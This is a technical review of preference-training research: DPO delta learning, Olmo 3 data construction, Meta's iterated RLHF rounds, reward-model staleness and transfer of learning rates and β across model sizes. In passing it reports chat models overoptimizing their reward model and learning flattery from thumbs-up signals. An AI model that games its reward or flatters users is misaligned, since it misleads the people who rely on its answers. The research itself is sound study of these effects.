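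Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets, one for each possible pairing of seven Qwen models, and used GPT-4o's five-point ratings to measure the difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses. Results improved until this difference reached about 0.55 and then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses also mattered, but mainly when it was well below that of the model in training. Chosen responses from Qwen 1.5B, which scored 11.4 points lower than the Tülu model, produced a gain of only 2.1 points. Using chosen responses from the 72B model instead of the 3B model added little.

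Two datasets made the model worse. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. During training, both the chosen and the rejected responses became less probable, which the DPO loss allows. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then makes good text less probable.

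*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defends the more traditional view that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. It argues that a wide gap between chosen and rejected responses helps mostly because it tends to come with a better chosen response. The Qwen results fit this view when the chosen responses are much weaker than the model, but they are hard to reconcile with it above that level, where far better chosen responses made almost no difference.

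It is also unclear which differences between chosen and rejected responses are useful. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) sampled solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems from a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter one. All four combinations of correct and incorrect answers as chosen and rejected responses raised the score, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0, including the one that preferred incorrect answers to correct ones. Something other than the final answer must account for part of the gain, perhaps the style of the reasoning or some general effect of DPO. In Geng and colleagues' work, by contrast, training Llama 8B to prefer its own answers to a 3B model's raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3, while training it on the reversed preferences lowered the average to 63.2.

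### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Here a model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the correct one. Let α₀ be the cosine of this angle for the student, α_c for the better teacher and α_r for the worse one. A cosine of 1 means perfect accuracy.

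Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it, on average, along the difference between the two teachers' directions. The part of this movement that points the right way is α_c − α_r. It is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, however bad both are. The rest comes from the teachers' errors. The student improves, at least at first, if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · n

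where n measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, the cosines are about 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the left side is about 0.10. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated errors are almost always close to perpendicular, so n is usually tiny. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers would improve the student.

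The 90% figure depends on drawing the teachers at random. Real language models have consistent tendencies, so any two of them will differ in the same ways on thousands of prompts.

### Delta learning in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute soon used the idea in Olmo 3. Geng and Lambert (2026) describe in *Research in the Wild* how the developers came to use it. The developers first modernised the UltraFeedback procedure with a newer judge and stronger models, but this didn't help. A 7B development model averaged 51.9 before preference training, 55.5 after training on the previous Olmo generation's preference data, and 55.4 after training on the modernised data. The developers suspected that the models in the pool had all become so good that the chosen and rejected responses were too similar.

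The remedy was to make the rejected responses worse. Always including weak models in the pool raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the lowest-rated response raised it to 57.4. Training on pairs built without a judge, with chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, gave 57.6. Combining these pairs with the judged ones gave 60.4, so the judge's labels evidently still helped.

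DPO also outperformed further SFT in the development of the Olmo 3 version that reasons at length before answering. Further SFT on Qwen3 32B's responses lowered a development model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same model, with those responses as chosen and Qwen3 0.6B's as rejected, raised it from 70.3 to 72.9.

The pairs also had side effects that the original experiments hadn't dealt with. Geng and Lambert recall models that introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Other models seemed to hallucinate more despite better scores on hallucination tests, which they attribute to length bias. Larger models tend to write longer answers, so labelling the larger model's answer as the preferred one also rewards length. For ordinary chat, the Olmo 3 developers kept only pairs in which the two answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

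### When two generators are too few

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied these habits directly. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in a share p_c of its responses and the smaller one in a share p_r. If the two models write independently, a rule that looks only at bullet points, and guesses when they don't settle the matter, picks the chosen response with accuracy

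½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|

Suppose the same two models write every preference pair, and one model's answer is always labeled as better. If that model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the other does in 30%, a rule that picks the answer with bullet points, and guesses when both or neither have them, is right 80% of the time without considering what the answers say. Adding more prompts doesn't help, because the same two models still write every pair. With a varied pool of models, one that often uses bullet points wins some comparisons and loses others, so the rule becomes less useful.

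For their main test, Curci and colleagues took a dataset made for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. It contained responses from many models that a judge had ranked. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3 4B (chosen) and Qwen3 0.6B (rejected). The table shows the change in average score across seven benchmarks after DPO.

| Model in training | Many models and a judge | One pair of models |
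|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +1.64 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | −1.02 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | +1.14 | −2.99 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | −0.71 |
| Aya 23 8B | +1.77 | +0.76 |

Data from a single pair of generators did worse than the original data every time. The result was similar for the 1B OLMo 2 SFT model, which the prompts were meant for. It gained 4.80 points on four benchmarks when trained on the original data, but lost an average of 0.14 points when trained on data from a single pair, across five different pairs.

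The models trained on single-pair data were nevertheless about 27% better at telling chosen from rejected responses during training, as one would expect if they had learned a shortcut. One possible shortcut was length, since Qwen3 4B's answer was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs, while the chosen answer was longer in 55% of pairs in the original data. But pairs from two OLMo 2 models barely differed in length and also gave poor results. For mathematics prompts, a simple classifier that saw only formatting, such as bold text and numbered lists, could still separate the responses of one such model pair with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 1 for another pair of models.

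Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models of varying ability, still without a judge, rather than removing the formatting differences and retraining. The evidence that the shortcuts caused the poor results is therefore indirect. The average gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2 1.5B and from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma 2 2B. It rose slightly for Qwen1.5 4B and not at all for Mistral. All four models still did better with the original data, so variety alone doesn't replace the judge.

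These results don't overturn the match with Tülu 3, which Geng and colleagues got with SFT checkpoints of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Curci and colleagues did not retrain those checkpoints. Most of their models were finished assistants, and their only SFT checkpoint had 1 billion parameters. Single-pair data also needed lower learning rates, which Curci and colleagues began to try only after their first experiments, so the table may slightly understate how well it works. Even so, the evidence closest in size to a student pipeline favours judged responses from many models.

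### What one run on UltraFeedback suggests

A student who runs DPO once on UltraFeedback is using data from a procedure that open recipes still build on, in which varied models write four responses to each prompt and a capable judge rates them. If the half-billion-parameter model improves, the student can fairly conclude that preferences among other models' answers are useful training data. The 1B OLMo 2 result supports that conclusion.

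Conclusions about the amount of data are much riskier. If the student adds the unused UltraFeedback pairs, which repeat the same prompts, and sees no improvement, that shows that repeating prompts adds little, not that 64,000 pairs is all the model needs. In Lambert and colleagues' tests at 8B, the extra pairs didn't help either, but new prompts did. Those tests can't show whether a half-billion-parameter model stops benefiting from new prompts sooner.

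Every label in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4, so one run also can't show what a different judge would have done. At 8B, four other judges did about as well as GPT-4o, and labelling by model size matched a full judged dataset, so it would be wrong for the student to credit GPT-4 with the whole result. Labels still matter, though, because the size rule did badly in Curci and colleagues' tests.

The role of strong answers is the hardest thing to see at this scale. Every open model in UltraFeedback's pool has at least 7 billion parameters, at least 14 times as many as the student's model, so most chosen responses are probably better than anything the student's model would write. SFT on them would probably help too, so the student could reasonably conclude that DPO works by showing a model better answers to copy. That explanation fails for Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3, which got worse when trained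 to copy the chosen responses but improved when trained to prefer them to weaker ones.

If DPO does harm the student's half-billion-parameter model, the cause could be that both answers in a pair are far too good for it. Lambert and colleagues suspected the opposite problem at 70B, where many of UltraFeedback's answers are too weak. Pairs of Qwen 72B and 32B responses were too good for an 8B model and made it worse. UltraFeedback's pairs often differ more in quality than those did, so the student's model may not have this problem, but a student who saw it could easily blame DPO or the learning rate for what is partly a mismatch between the model and the data.

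## What do repeated rounds of training change?

A student who runs DPO on UltraFeedback uses the same pairs however much the model changes. Lambert and colleagues used a more elaborate pipeline for Tülu 3, with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, but they also went through it only once. *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describe a repeated cycle. Meta's developers collected new responses from their latest models and labels for them, then trained again, five times for Llama 2 and six times for Llama 3. People call both approaches multi-stage, so here a stage is one step in a fixed sequence, and a round is one pass through a repeated cycle.

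### Why reward models go stale

Training is repeated largely because a reward model becomes less accurate as the chat model it scores changes. Suppose the chat model at first gives the panicking presenter a blunt answer about half the time, and the reward model learns that warm answers are better. After training, almost every answer is warm. The reward model now has to distinguish warm answers that give good advice from those that give none, and it has seen few such pairs. Llama 2's developers therefore collected new preferences on the latest model's responses before each round.

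More labels on the old responses may not solve the problem. A reward model that can't represent people's preferences exactly can only approximate them, and training produces the approximation that best fits the training responses. A different set of responses would lead to a different approximation. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) concludes that even unlimited reward-model data may not lead to the best chat model.

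Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, measured staleness in a commercial product. They trained 15 versions of a chat model for Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The table shows how often successive reward models agreed with annotators on each batch of preferences. Each reward model had trained on all the data up to its date. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

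| Reward model | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model's accuracy dropped by 15 points on the next batch. On preferences that annotators gave while talking with the chat model, it dropped from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is no better than guessing. But the September model did as well on December's batch as on October's, even with more time for the chat model to change. If changes in the chat model were the only cause, accuracy should have kept falling. The batches probably differed in other ways, such as their prompts or the questions for annotators, which changed as the product gained features.

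### What Meta refreshed in each round

| | *Llama 2* | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| Data for the reward model | All batches so far, plus public datasets | All batches so far | All batches so far |
| Data for the chat model | Best samples from the previous round, later from all rounds | New SFT data, and mostly the latest preference batches for DPO | New samples and prompts from recent conversations |
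| Starting point each round | Base model | Pretrained model | Llama 3.1 70B |

Llama 2's annotators wrote prompts and chose between responses from two variants of the model. Meta collected more than 1.4 million of these comparisons in weekly batches. For the first four versions, it used only rejection sampling, in which it sampled several answers to a prompt and fine-tuned the model on the one with the highest reward. It then added PPO. The third version trained only on samples from the second and became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then included the best samples from all earlier rounds and said this fixed the problem, but gave no figures.

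For Llama 3, Meta replaced PPO with DPO and made the prompts harder as the model improved. The reward model trained on all the preference data, but DPO used mostly the newest batches, so that the responses it trained on would resemble the current model's own. In early rounds, Meta found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in the data and wrote rules to remove or rebalance them.

In all three projects, the developers kept their data from round to round but restarted the chat model from an earlier checkpoint. Unwanted behavior could therefore return through the data, but not directly through the weights.

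The 2026 report differs mainly in the source of the prompts and the final test. After launch, many prompts came from users' conversations with the deployed model, and Meta tested each new version on randomly assigned users for seven days. In one test, reinforcement learning with prompts from conversations with the latest version, instead of older prompts, raised the amount of use among active users by 10.6%. But engagement is a questionable measure of quality. Nie and colleagues themselves found that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model trained on those signals could learn to flatter.

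Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement. The exception was version 12. By the reward model's scores, it beat the previous version on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. The amount of use among active users fell by 2.9%. The developers concluded that they had overfitted to the reward model, and afterwards aimed to keep its win rates below 65%. They also changed the annotation guidelines and the data to reduce emoji use, which had spiked in versions 11 and 12. Engagement then recovered, and version 14 was one of the best. But the 65% limit rests largely on one failure, and emojis can't be the whole explanation, because version 11 was a great success.

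Later rounds don't always repeat the same method. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) reports on multilingual post-training with a focus on Indian languages. In its second round, a trained judge model compares pairs of answers and supplies the reward. The third round is distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs and uses no reward model. These rounds are closer to Tülu 3's stages than to repetitions of one method.

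### A controlled test at classroom size

Meta changed many things between rounds, so its reports can't show which changes mattered. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran a controlled experiment using a chat model with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million. A fixed reward model with 7 billion parameters, called the gold model, labelled the training pairs instead of human annotators. Its score also served as the measure of true quality.

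In each of four rounds, the latest chat model wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions and the gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new small reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. They varied three things between rounds, using eight random seeds for nearly every setup:

- The reward model's data could be the latest pairs, all pairs so far, or a sample from every round that kept the total constant.
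- The reward could come from the newest reward model, from the average or lowest score of all of them, or from a single model with their averaged weights.
- The chat model could start from the SFT model, from the previous round's model, or from a blend of the previous round's starting and final weights.

Pooling all the pairs and restarting from the SFT model worked best. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the SFT model passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at that divergence with all three ways of choosing the data, as long as the chat model restarted from SFT. Pooling has an advantage because the reward model has four times as many pairs by then. But training on only the latest 1,000 pairs also clearly beat the first round, so the fresh responses must have helped too.

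When the reward models had 70 million parameters, combining them did no better than using the newest one. At 160 million, using their average or lowest score worked nearly as well as pooling the data. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Recovery from overoptimization depended heavily on the weights each round started from. When each round continued from the previous chat model, the model overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Blending the weights gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover. These results support Meta's practice of restarting the chat model.

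The first round was probably worse than it would be in production, because β was only 0.0001. At that setting, a KL divergence of 200 lowers the reward by 0.02 points. Llama 2's β was 50 to 100 times larger, although the two projects scaled their rewards differently. The gold model's scoring also stayed fixed, whereas human annotators' standards might change.

### How errors pass from one round to the next

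*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) adds evidence for restarting. In its experiments, models trained repeatedly on their own outputs, and their traits usually did not grow stronger. DPO could amplify a trait when each cycle continued from the last, but not when each cycle restarted from the initial model. Repeated SFT occasionally amplified a trait too, but rerunning it with a new random seed usually did not reproduce the effect.

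Errors can also enter through the labels. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) analyses repeated DPO on mathematics, where a program or model checks several attempts at each problem. Suppose the model can't solve a problem and the checker accepts 2% of wrong answers. The chance that at least one wrong answer passes is 15% with 8 attempts and 73% with 64. DPO then trains the model to prefer that answer, and if the next round continues from this model, it starts with that preference. Meta found that training Llama 3 405B on its own programming answers didn't help and could make it worse. Meta then ran the code and gave the model the resulting errors to fix, which provided a check from outside the model.

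Prompts can also introduce errors. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the reward model's input so that it couldn't reward them directly. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They attributed the rise to the conversation histories in the prompts, because the chat model tends to copy the style of earlier replies.

A bias can grow more slowly in later rounds even if nobody has corrected it. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) followed an unwanted bias through five rounds. It grew quickly in the first three, more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth, when response quality also improved more slowly. By the fifth round, the best model from the previous round showed the bias in nearly every response, so both responses in most new pairs had it and the labels no longer favoured it. Such pairs don't teach the model to avoid the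 bias either, so a model that already has it could easily keep it.

### Why Tülu 3 left out repeated sampling

Lambert and colleagues tried two methods that would have brought Tülu 3 closer to Meta's rounds. The first was online DPO, in which the current model writes two responses, a reward model picks the better one, and DPO trains on the result. The responses are new, but the reward model stays the same. They trained a reward model on 82,000 public preference pairs and then on synthetic mathematics pairs, and used it to continue training a Tülu 3 DPO checkpoint on mathematics problems. After 200,000 sampled responses, scores on grade-school problems had barely changed and scores on competition problems had fallen. Changing the sampling temperature and the KL penalty didn't solve this, and they moved on without testing the method extensively.

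The second was rejection sampling, which came closer to a full round. They sampled new responses to the SFT prompts, had a judge rank them, and used the best for SFT and the others to build preference pairs. They planned to repeat the whole pipeline on the new data until the results stopped improving, but the gains were too small to justify the computation. Publicly available judges often struggled to pick the best response. Results were much better when the original response was also a candidate, perhaps because the new ones were often worse.

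These trials don't show that repeated rounds are useless. Meta trained its reward models on large numbers of human comparisons of its own models' responses, and the Tülu 3 team had no such data. Nie and colleagues also used online DPO in their product before switching to GRPO, which increased engagement by a further 1.5%. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that most open recipes use fewer rounds and much less data than closed ones. Open recipes are therefore a poor substitute for production when studying the effect of repeated rounds.

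### What two rounds on a small model can show

A student needs a second round of training to see a reward model go stale. After the first round, the student can sample new pairs from the trained model, have the same large reward model label them, and test the first small reward model on them. If accuracy drops, the small reward model could be stale, or the new pairs may be harder. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs in which one response was significantly better, but on only 54.7% of those with a negligible difference. To tell which explanation is right, the student can train a second reward model on some of the new pairs and compare both models on the rest.

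Two rounds can also show inherited errors. The student can run the second round twice on the same data, starting once from the SFT model and once from the first round's model. Wolf and colleagues saw a difference between these two starting points by the second round. Their four rounds took about 35 hours per seed on one A100 GPU, not counting the final scoring, so two should take roughly half as long. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) has a useful design for a DPO exercise, in which researchers flip a known share of the labels in each round so they know how much error they have added. Either exercise needs several seeds.

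If the model does better after the second round, the student still won't know whether the extra round helped or the final data were better. *ABot-ER* (2026), a report on models that reason about physical surroundings, controls for this by comparing a chain of six training passes with a single pass that starts from the same original model and uses the same final data.

Two rounds of training show students only part of how a team recovers from a bad model. A student can deliberately overtrain the model in the first round and see whether the second repairs it. Meta, however, first had to discover that version 12 was bad, even though its high score on user traffic made it look unusually good. Discovering this required a second set of prompts and a test on real users, and the repair included new instructions for annotators.

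Changes in the labels are even harder to reproduce, because a fixed judge applies the same standards in both rounds. Switching judges would show the effect of a sudden change, but not of annotators gradually changing their minds. Two rounds are also too few to show gains levelling off after the third, or a bias that grows quickly for three rounds and then slows.

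## Do settings and method rankings carry over to larger models?

Every stage of post-training needs a learning rate, usually a β, and a choice of algorithm. Testing many combinations on a large model takes a lot of compute. For Tülu 3, one DPO run took about 80 GPU hours at 8 billion parameters and about 1,200 at 70 billion. Finding the best combination on a small model and reusing it on the large one would take much less, and a student who has just tuned a half-billion-parameter model might expect this to work.

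### Nine settings on five models

But in the Qwen3 experiments by Mahadik and colleagues, settings that did well on the small models tended to do badly on the large ones. The researchers gave each base model the same SFT, on 1.9 million examples from Olmo 3's public data, and then trained it on 258,622 of Olmo 3's preference pairs. They tried nine settings on every model, combining learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They then added one to nine more settings per model to explore the most promising region at each size.

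The researchers used eleven benchmarks. In four, including MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, an LLM judge compares chat answers. The other seven need no judge and cover science, grade-school mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and following exact instructions. They scored the chat answers twice, once with an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge and once with Google's Gemma 4 31B. To combine benchmarks with different scales, they converted each score to standard deviations above or below that benchmark's average, then averaged the results.

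The settings mattered a great deal. At 4 billion parameters, the model trained with the best settings scored 295 Elo points above the one trained with the worst, so it should win about 85% of comparisons between the two. DPO's gain over the SFT model was only 176 points, and the worst settings left the model worse than it was before DPO.

To compare the order of the settings at two model sizes, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. It ranks the settings for each model and takes the difference d between a setting's two ranks. For nine settings,

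ρ = 1 − Σd² / 120

The rank correlation ρ is 1 when two orders are identical, −1 when they are opposite and about 0 when they are unrelated. For chat quality, ρ was 0.70 between the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models and between 0.48 and 0.82 among the three larger models. The six correlations between a small model and a large one ranged from −0.13 to −0.72.

With only nine settings, two random orders would have a correlation of at least 0.70 in either direction about 4% of the time, so most of the negative values could individually be chance. The six correlations also aren't independent, because they come from only five rankings. Still, random variation between runs would tend to pull correlations towards zero, and all six were negative. The split between small and large models also appears when all eleven benchmarks count equally. The two small models then agree even better, at 0.93,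 and the correlations between small and large models run from −0.25 to −0.78. But agreement among the larger models mostly disappears, with a correlation of −0.02 between the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models.

The two judges' rankings had a correlation of −0.27 at 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 0.90 to 0.98 at the larger sizes. Mahadik and colleagues suggest that the smallest model's answers may be too similar for judges to tell apart. Most student pipelines use models of about this size, so a student who uses only one judge could choose a learning rate that a second judge would rank near the bottom.

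The best settings also depended on the benchmarks. The table gives the best learning rate and β of all the settings tested at each size.

| Model | Best for chat | Best on the other seven benchmarks | Best on all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 4B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
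| 8B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 14B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 |

The best learning rate for chat fell by a factor of ten from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. At 8 billion, it was a tenth of the best rate for the other seven benchmarks. Many of the best rates were at the edge of the tested range, so the true best values may lie outside it.

A rank correlation doesn't show how much a bad choice costs. For this, the researchers used regret:

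regret = (best score − score of the chosen setting) / (best score − worst score)

Regret is 0 for the best setting and 1 for the worst. Among the nine shared settings, both small models did best overall with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.01. At 4 billion parameters, that setting was nearly the worst, with a regret of 0.997, but at 8 billion its regret was only 0.287. The best shared setting at 4 billion had the same β and half the learning rate, so the best and nearly worst settings were adjacent on the grid. Each setting was run only once, so it is unclear whether performance really drops that sharply or one run was unlucky.

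### Why the loss is a poor guide

Choosing the Qwen3 setting with the lowest loss on held-out pairs led to an average regret of 0.62 for chat and 0.50 for the other benchmarks. At 0.6 billion parameters, this choice was the worst setting for chat.

The loss was unreliable even among runs with the same β. A lower loss went with worse overall scores at 0.6 billion parameters (a correlation of −0.67) and with better ones at 14 billion (0.67). Another common measure is reward accuracy, the share of training pairs for which the chosen response has gained more log-probability than the rejected one. With β fixed, its correlation with the overall scores was 0.95 and 1.00 on the two smallest models, then −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11 on the larger ones. These figures rest on only a few learning rates for each β. But a student working at 0.6 billion parameters could find that reward accuracy is an almost perfect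 guide to the best learning rate, and it would be no use for choosing one at 4 billion.

β also affects the size of each update, as Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, explains. Let Δ be the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss. The strength with which a pair pushes the model is then

β · σ(−βΔ)

In the earlier example of the panicking presenter, Δ had reached 10. With β = 0.1, the strength is 0.1 × 0.27, or 0.027. With β = 0.5, it is only 0.003, because the loss on this pair is already close to zero. With β = 0.01, it is 0.005, because β itself is small. A lower β lets the model drift further but makes each step smaller, and training may stop long before the model drifts that far.

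Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate. The KL divergence from the reference model peaked at 0.83 per token with β = 0.002. It was 0.54 with β = 0.01, and the model hardly moved at very small β. In another experiment, he doubled β and halved the learning rate. The two runs had almost the same validation loss, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three and their AlpacaEval win rates by about 14 percentage points. He proposes dividing the loss by β, which leaves the best possible model unchanged and removes β's direct effect on the size of the updates.

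Most DPO training uses AdamW, an optimizer that rescales updates according to the recent size of the gradients. This rescaling hides much of the effect, though Kruzhilov still saw it at very small β. His models had 2.7 to 4 billion parameters, and he trained them all with LoRA. Mahadik and colleagues used AdamW and kept β at 0.01 or above, so the effect probably explains little of the reversal between their small and large models.

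Copying β alone from an open recipe is unsafe because the learning rate, the optimizer and the exact loss all change what β does. For example, Tülu 3's version of DPO divides each log-ratio by the length of the response, so for a 100-token answer, its final β of 5 is equivalent to 0.05 in the ordinary loss. Without that division, a β of 5 would be 50 times as strict as the common value of 0.1.

### New data can change the best learning rate

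Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine settings with UltraFeedback, using the same SFT models. The best learning rate overall was 4 × 10⁻⁶, the top of the range, at every size. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best setting for each dataset was the worst of the nine for the other. At 0.6 billion, the same setting was best for both, so a student comparing the two datasets at that size would not see that the best setting can depend on the dataset.

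The length of training may explain part of this. The UltraFeedback runs used 60,000 pairs and about 469 updates, compared with about 2,031 updates on the Olmo 3 data, and a higher learning rate can make up for fewer updates. The results don't support a simple rule that larger models need lower learning rates. On UltraFeedback, the best learning rate didn't fall as models got larger, although a decline could be hidden above the tested range. In the researchers' three Llama models, of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the best learning rate for chat halved with each increase in size, but the best rate on all eleven benchmarks doubled from 1 to 3 billion and then stayed the same.

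Tülu 3 used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO at 8 billion parameters and 2 × 10⁻⁷ at 70 and 405 billion. This is only weak evidence that larger models need smaller steps, because Tülu 3 lowered the rate partly by convention and then ran only a small search. In that search, the preference data mattered at least as much as model size. The 70B model scored higher at 5 × 10⁻⁷ than at 2 × 10⁻⁷ with an earlier preference mixture (72.7 versus 71.2), but lower with the final mixture (71.1 versus 74.4).

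Developers have a more systematic way to carry settings over to larger models in pretraining. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) describes rules for adjusting settings as a network gets wider or deeper, so that values from a small model remain useful on a large one. Even with these rules, the best settings change when a model is trained on more tokens. The experiments also judge settings by validation loss, which is a strong indicator of later performance in pretraining. Finding similar rules for DPO would first require a better measure than the loss.

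### Did SimPO go from worst to best?

The ranking of training algorithms may also change with model size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight methods in a single codebase, OXRL. Li started with Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and trained them on grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, using the dataset's solutions for SFT and the models' attempts for preference pairs.

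The most striking result concerns SimPO (simple preference optimization), a relative of DPO with no reference model. Its loss is

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_c|) · log π(y_c|x) − (β/|y_r|) · log π(y_r|x) − γ )

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses and tries to separate them by a target margin, which γ sets. At 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, it was the worst of the five methods that don't sample during training. At 7 billion it was the best, with 85.8% of the test problems correct. Li calls this a complete ranking inversion and attributes it to model scale.

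The scoring method accounts for much of it. Strict scoring counts an answer only if it appears in the expected format, while flexible scoring looks for a number in the response. The table shows both scores for Li's original runs.

| Method | 1.5B strict | 1.5B flexible | 3B strict | 3B flexible | 7B strict | 7B flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7% | 55.6% | 18.0% | 44.3% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
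| DPO | 51.2% | 49.8% | 16.5% | 42.9% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 43.4% | 43.1% | 6.9% | 40.6% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

At 3 billion parameters, the strict scores mostly measure answer format. Before this training, the model scored 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under flexible scoring. SFT and DPO raised the strict score, but all three methods lowered the flexible score by roughly 20 points. The large jump in strict scores from 3 to 7 billion parameters therefore shows very little about how much better the methods work on larger models.

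At 7 billion parameters, flexible scoring moves SimPO from first to fourth of five. DPO leads, followed by the related methods IPO and KTO, and SimPO beats SFT by only 9 problems out of 1,319. Flexible scoring is also flawed, because it usually takes the last number in the response and can miss a correct answer if the model keeps writing. This may be why SimPO's flexible score is lower than its strict one. SimPO may be better than fourth, but these results can't establish that it became the best method at mathematics.

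A different reversal is better supported. SFT beat DPO by 5.8 points at 1.5 billion parameters under flexible scoring, but trailed it by 4.7 points at 7 billion. Perhaps the larger model already solved these problems so well that training it to copy the dataset's solutions added little.

Even this comparison has a problem, because Li trained the 7B models only with LoRA and the smaller ones with full fine-tuning. Li also tried LoRA at 3B and found almost no difference from full fine-tuning, but that check used the strict scores, which mostly measure format. The LoRA scores for SFT and SimPO, 18.04% and 6.90%, also match the full fine-tuning scores to the last digit, which is surprising for such different training methods. Without a full fine-tuning run at 7B, the effects of size and LoRA can't be separated.

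SimPO's poor results on the small models may come partly from its settings. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, so to reach the target margin, the chosen response's average log-probability per token has to exceed the rejected response's by γ/β = 5. That makes the chosen response's tokens about 150 times as probable, on average, as the rejected response's. Tülu 3 tried SimPO with γ/β at 0.3 and 0.5. With Li's far larger target, the loss would have kept pushing the two responses' probabilities apart on nearly every pair, with no reference model to limit how far the trained model drifted.

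### A seed bug and twenty versions of DPO

Li discovered after the main experiments that changing the random seed had not changed most of the runs. Every fine-tuning run starts from the same pretrained weights, so the order of the examples is the main source of randomness. OXRL shuffled the data with PyTorch's DistributedSampler but never changed its default seed of 0. As a result, three DPO runs at 1.5 billion parameters all scored exactly 51.18%, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of reproducibility.

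After fixing the bug, Li got DPO scores of 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%, and SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. For both methods, every new run scored below the original runs. The methods ranked in the same order when Li repeated experiments at 1.5B and 3B parameters, but the 7B results predate the fix. SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at 7B is smaller than the 4.7-point drop in SimPO's average at 1.5B after the fix.

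The same study compares 20 versions of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each. Average scores ranged from 38.2% to 53.9%, and ordinary DPO got 49.8%. Li tested each of the other 19 against ordinary DPO and required a p-value below 0.0026 to allow for the number of comparisons. Only SimPO differed significantly, and it scored lower. Li concludes that changes to the loss make a negligible difference and that people can safely use ordinary DPO.

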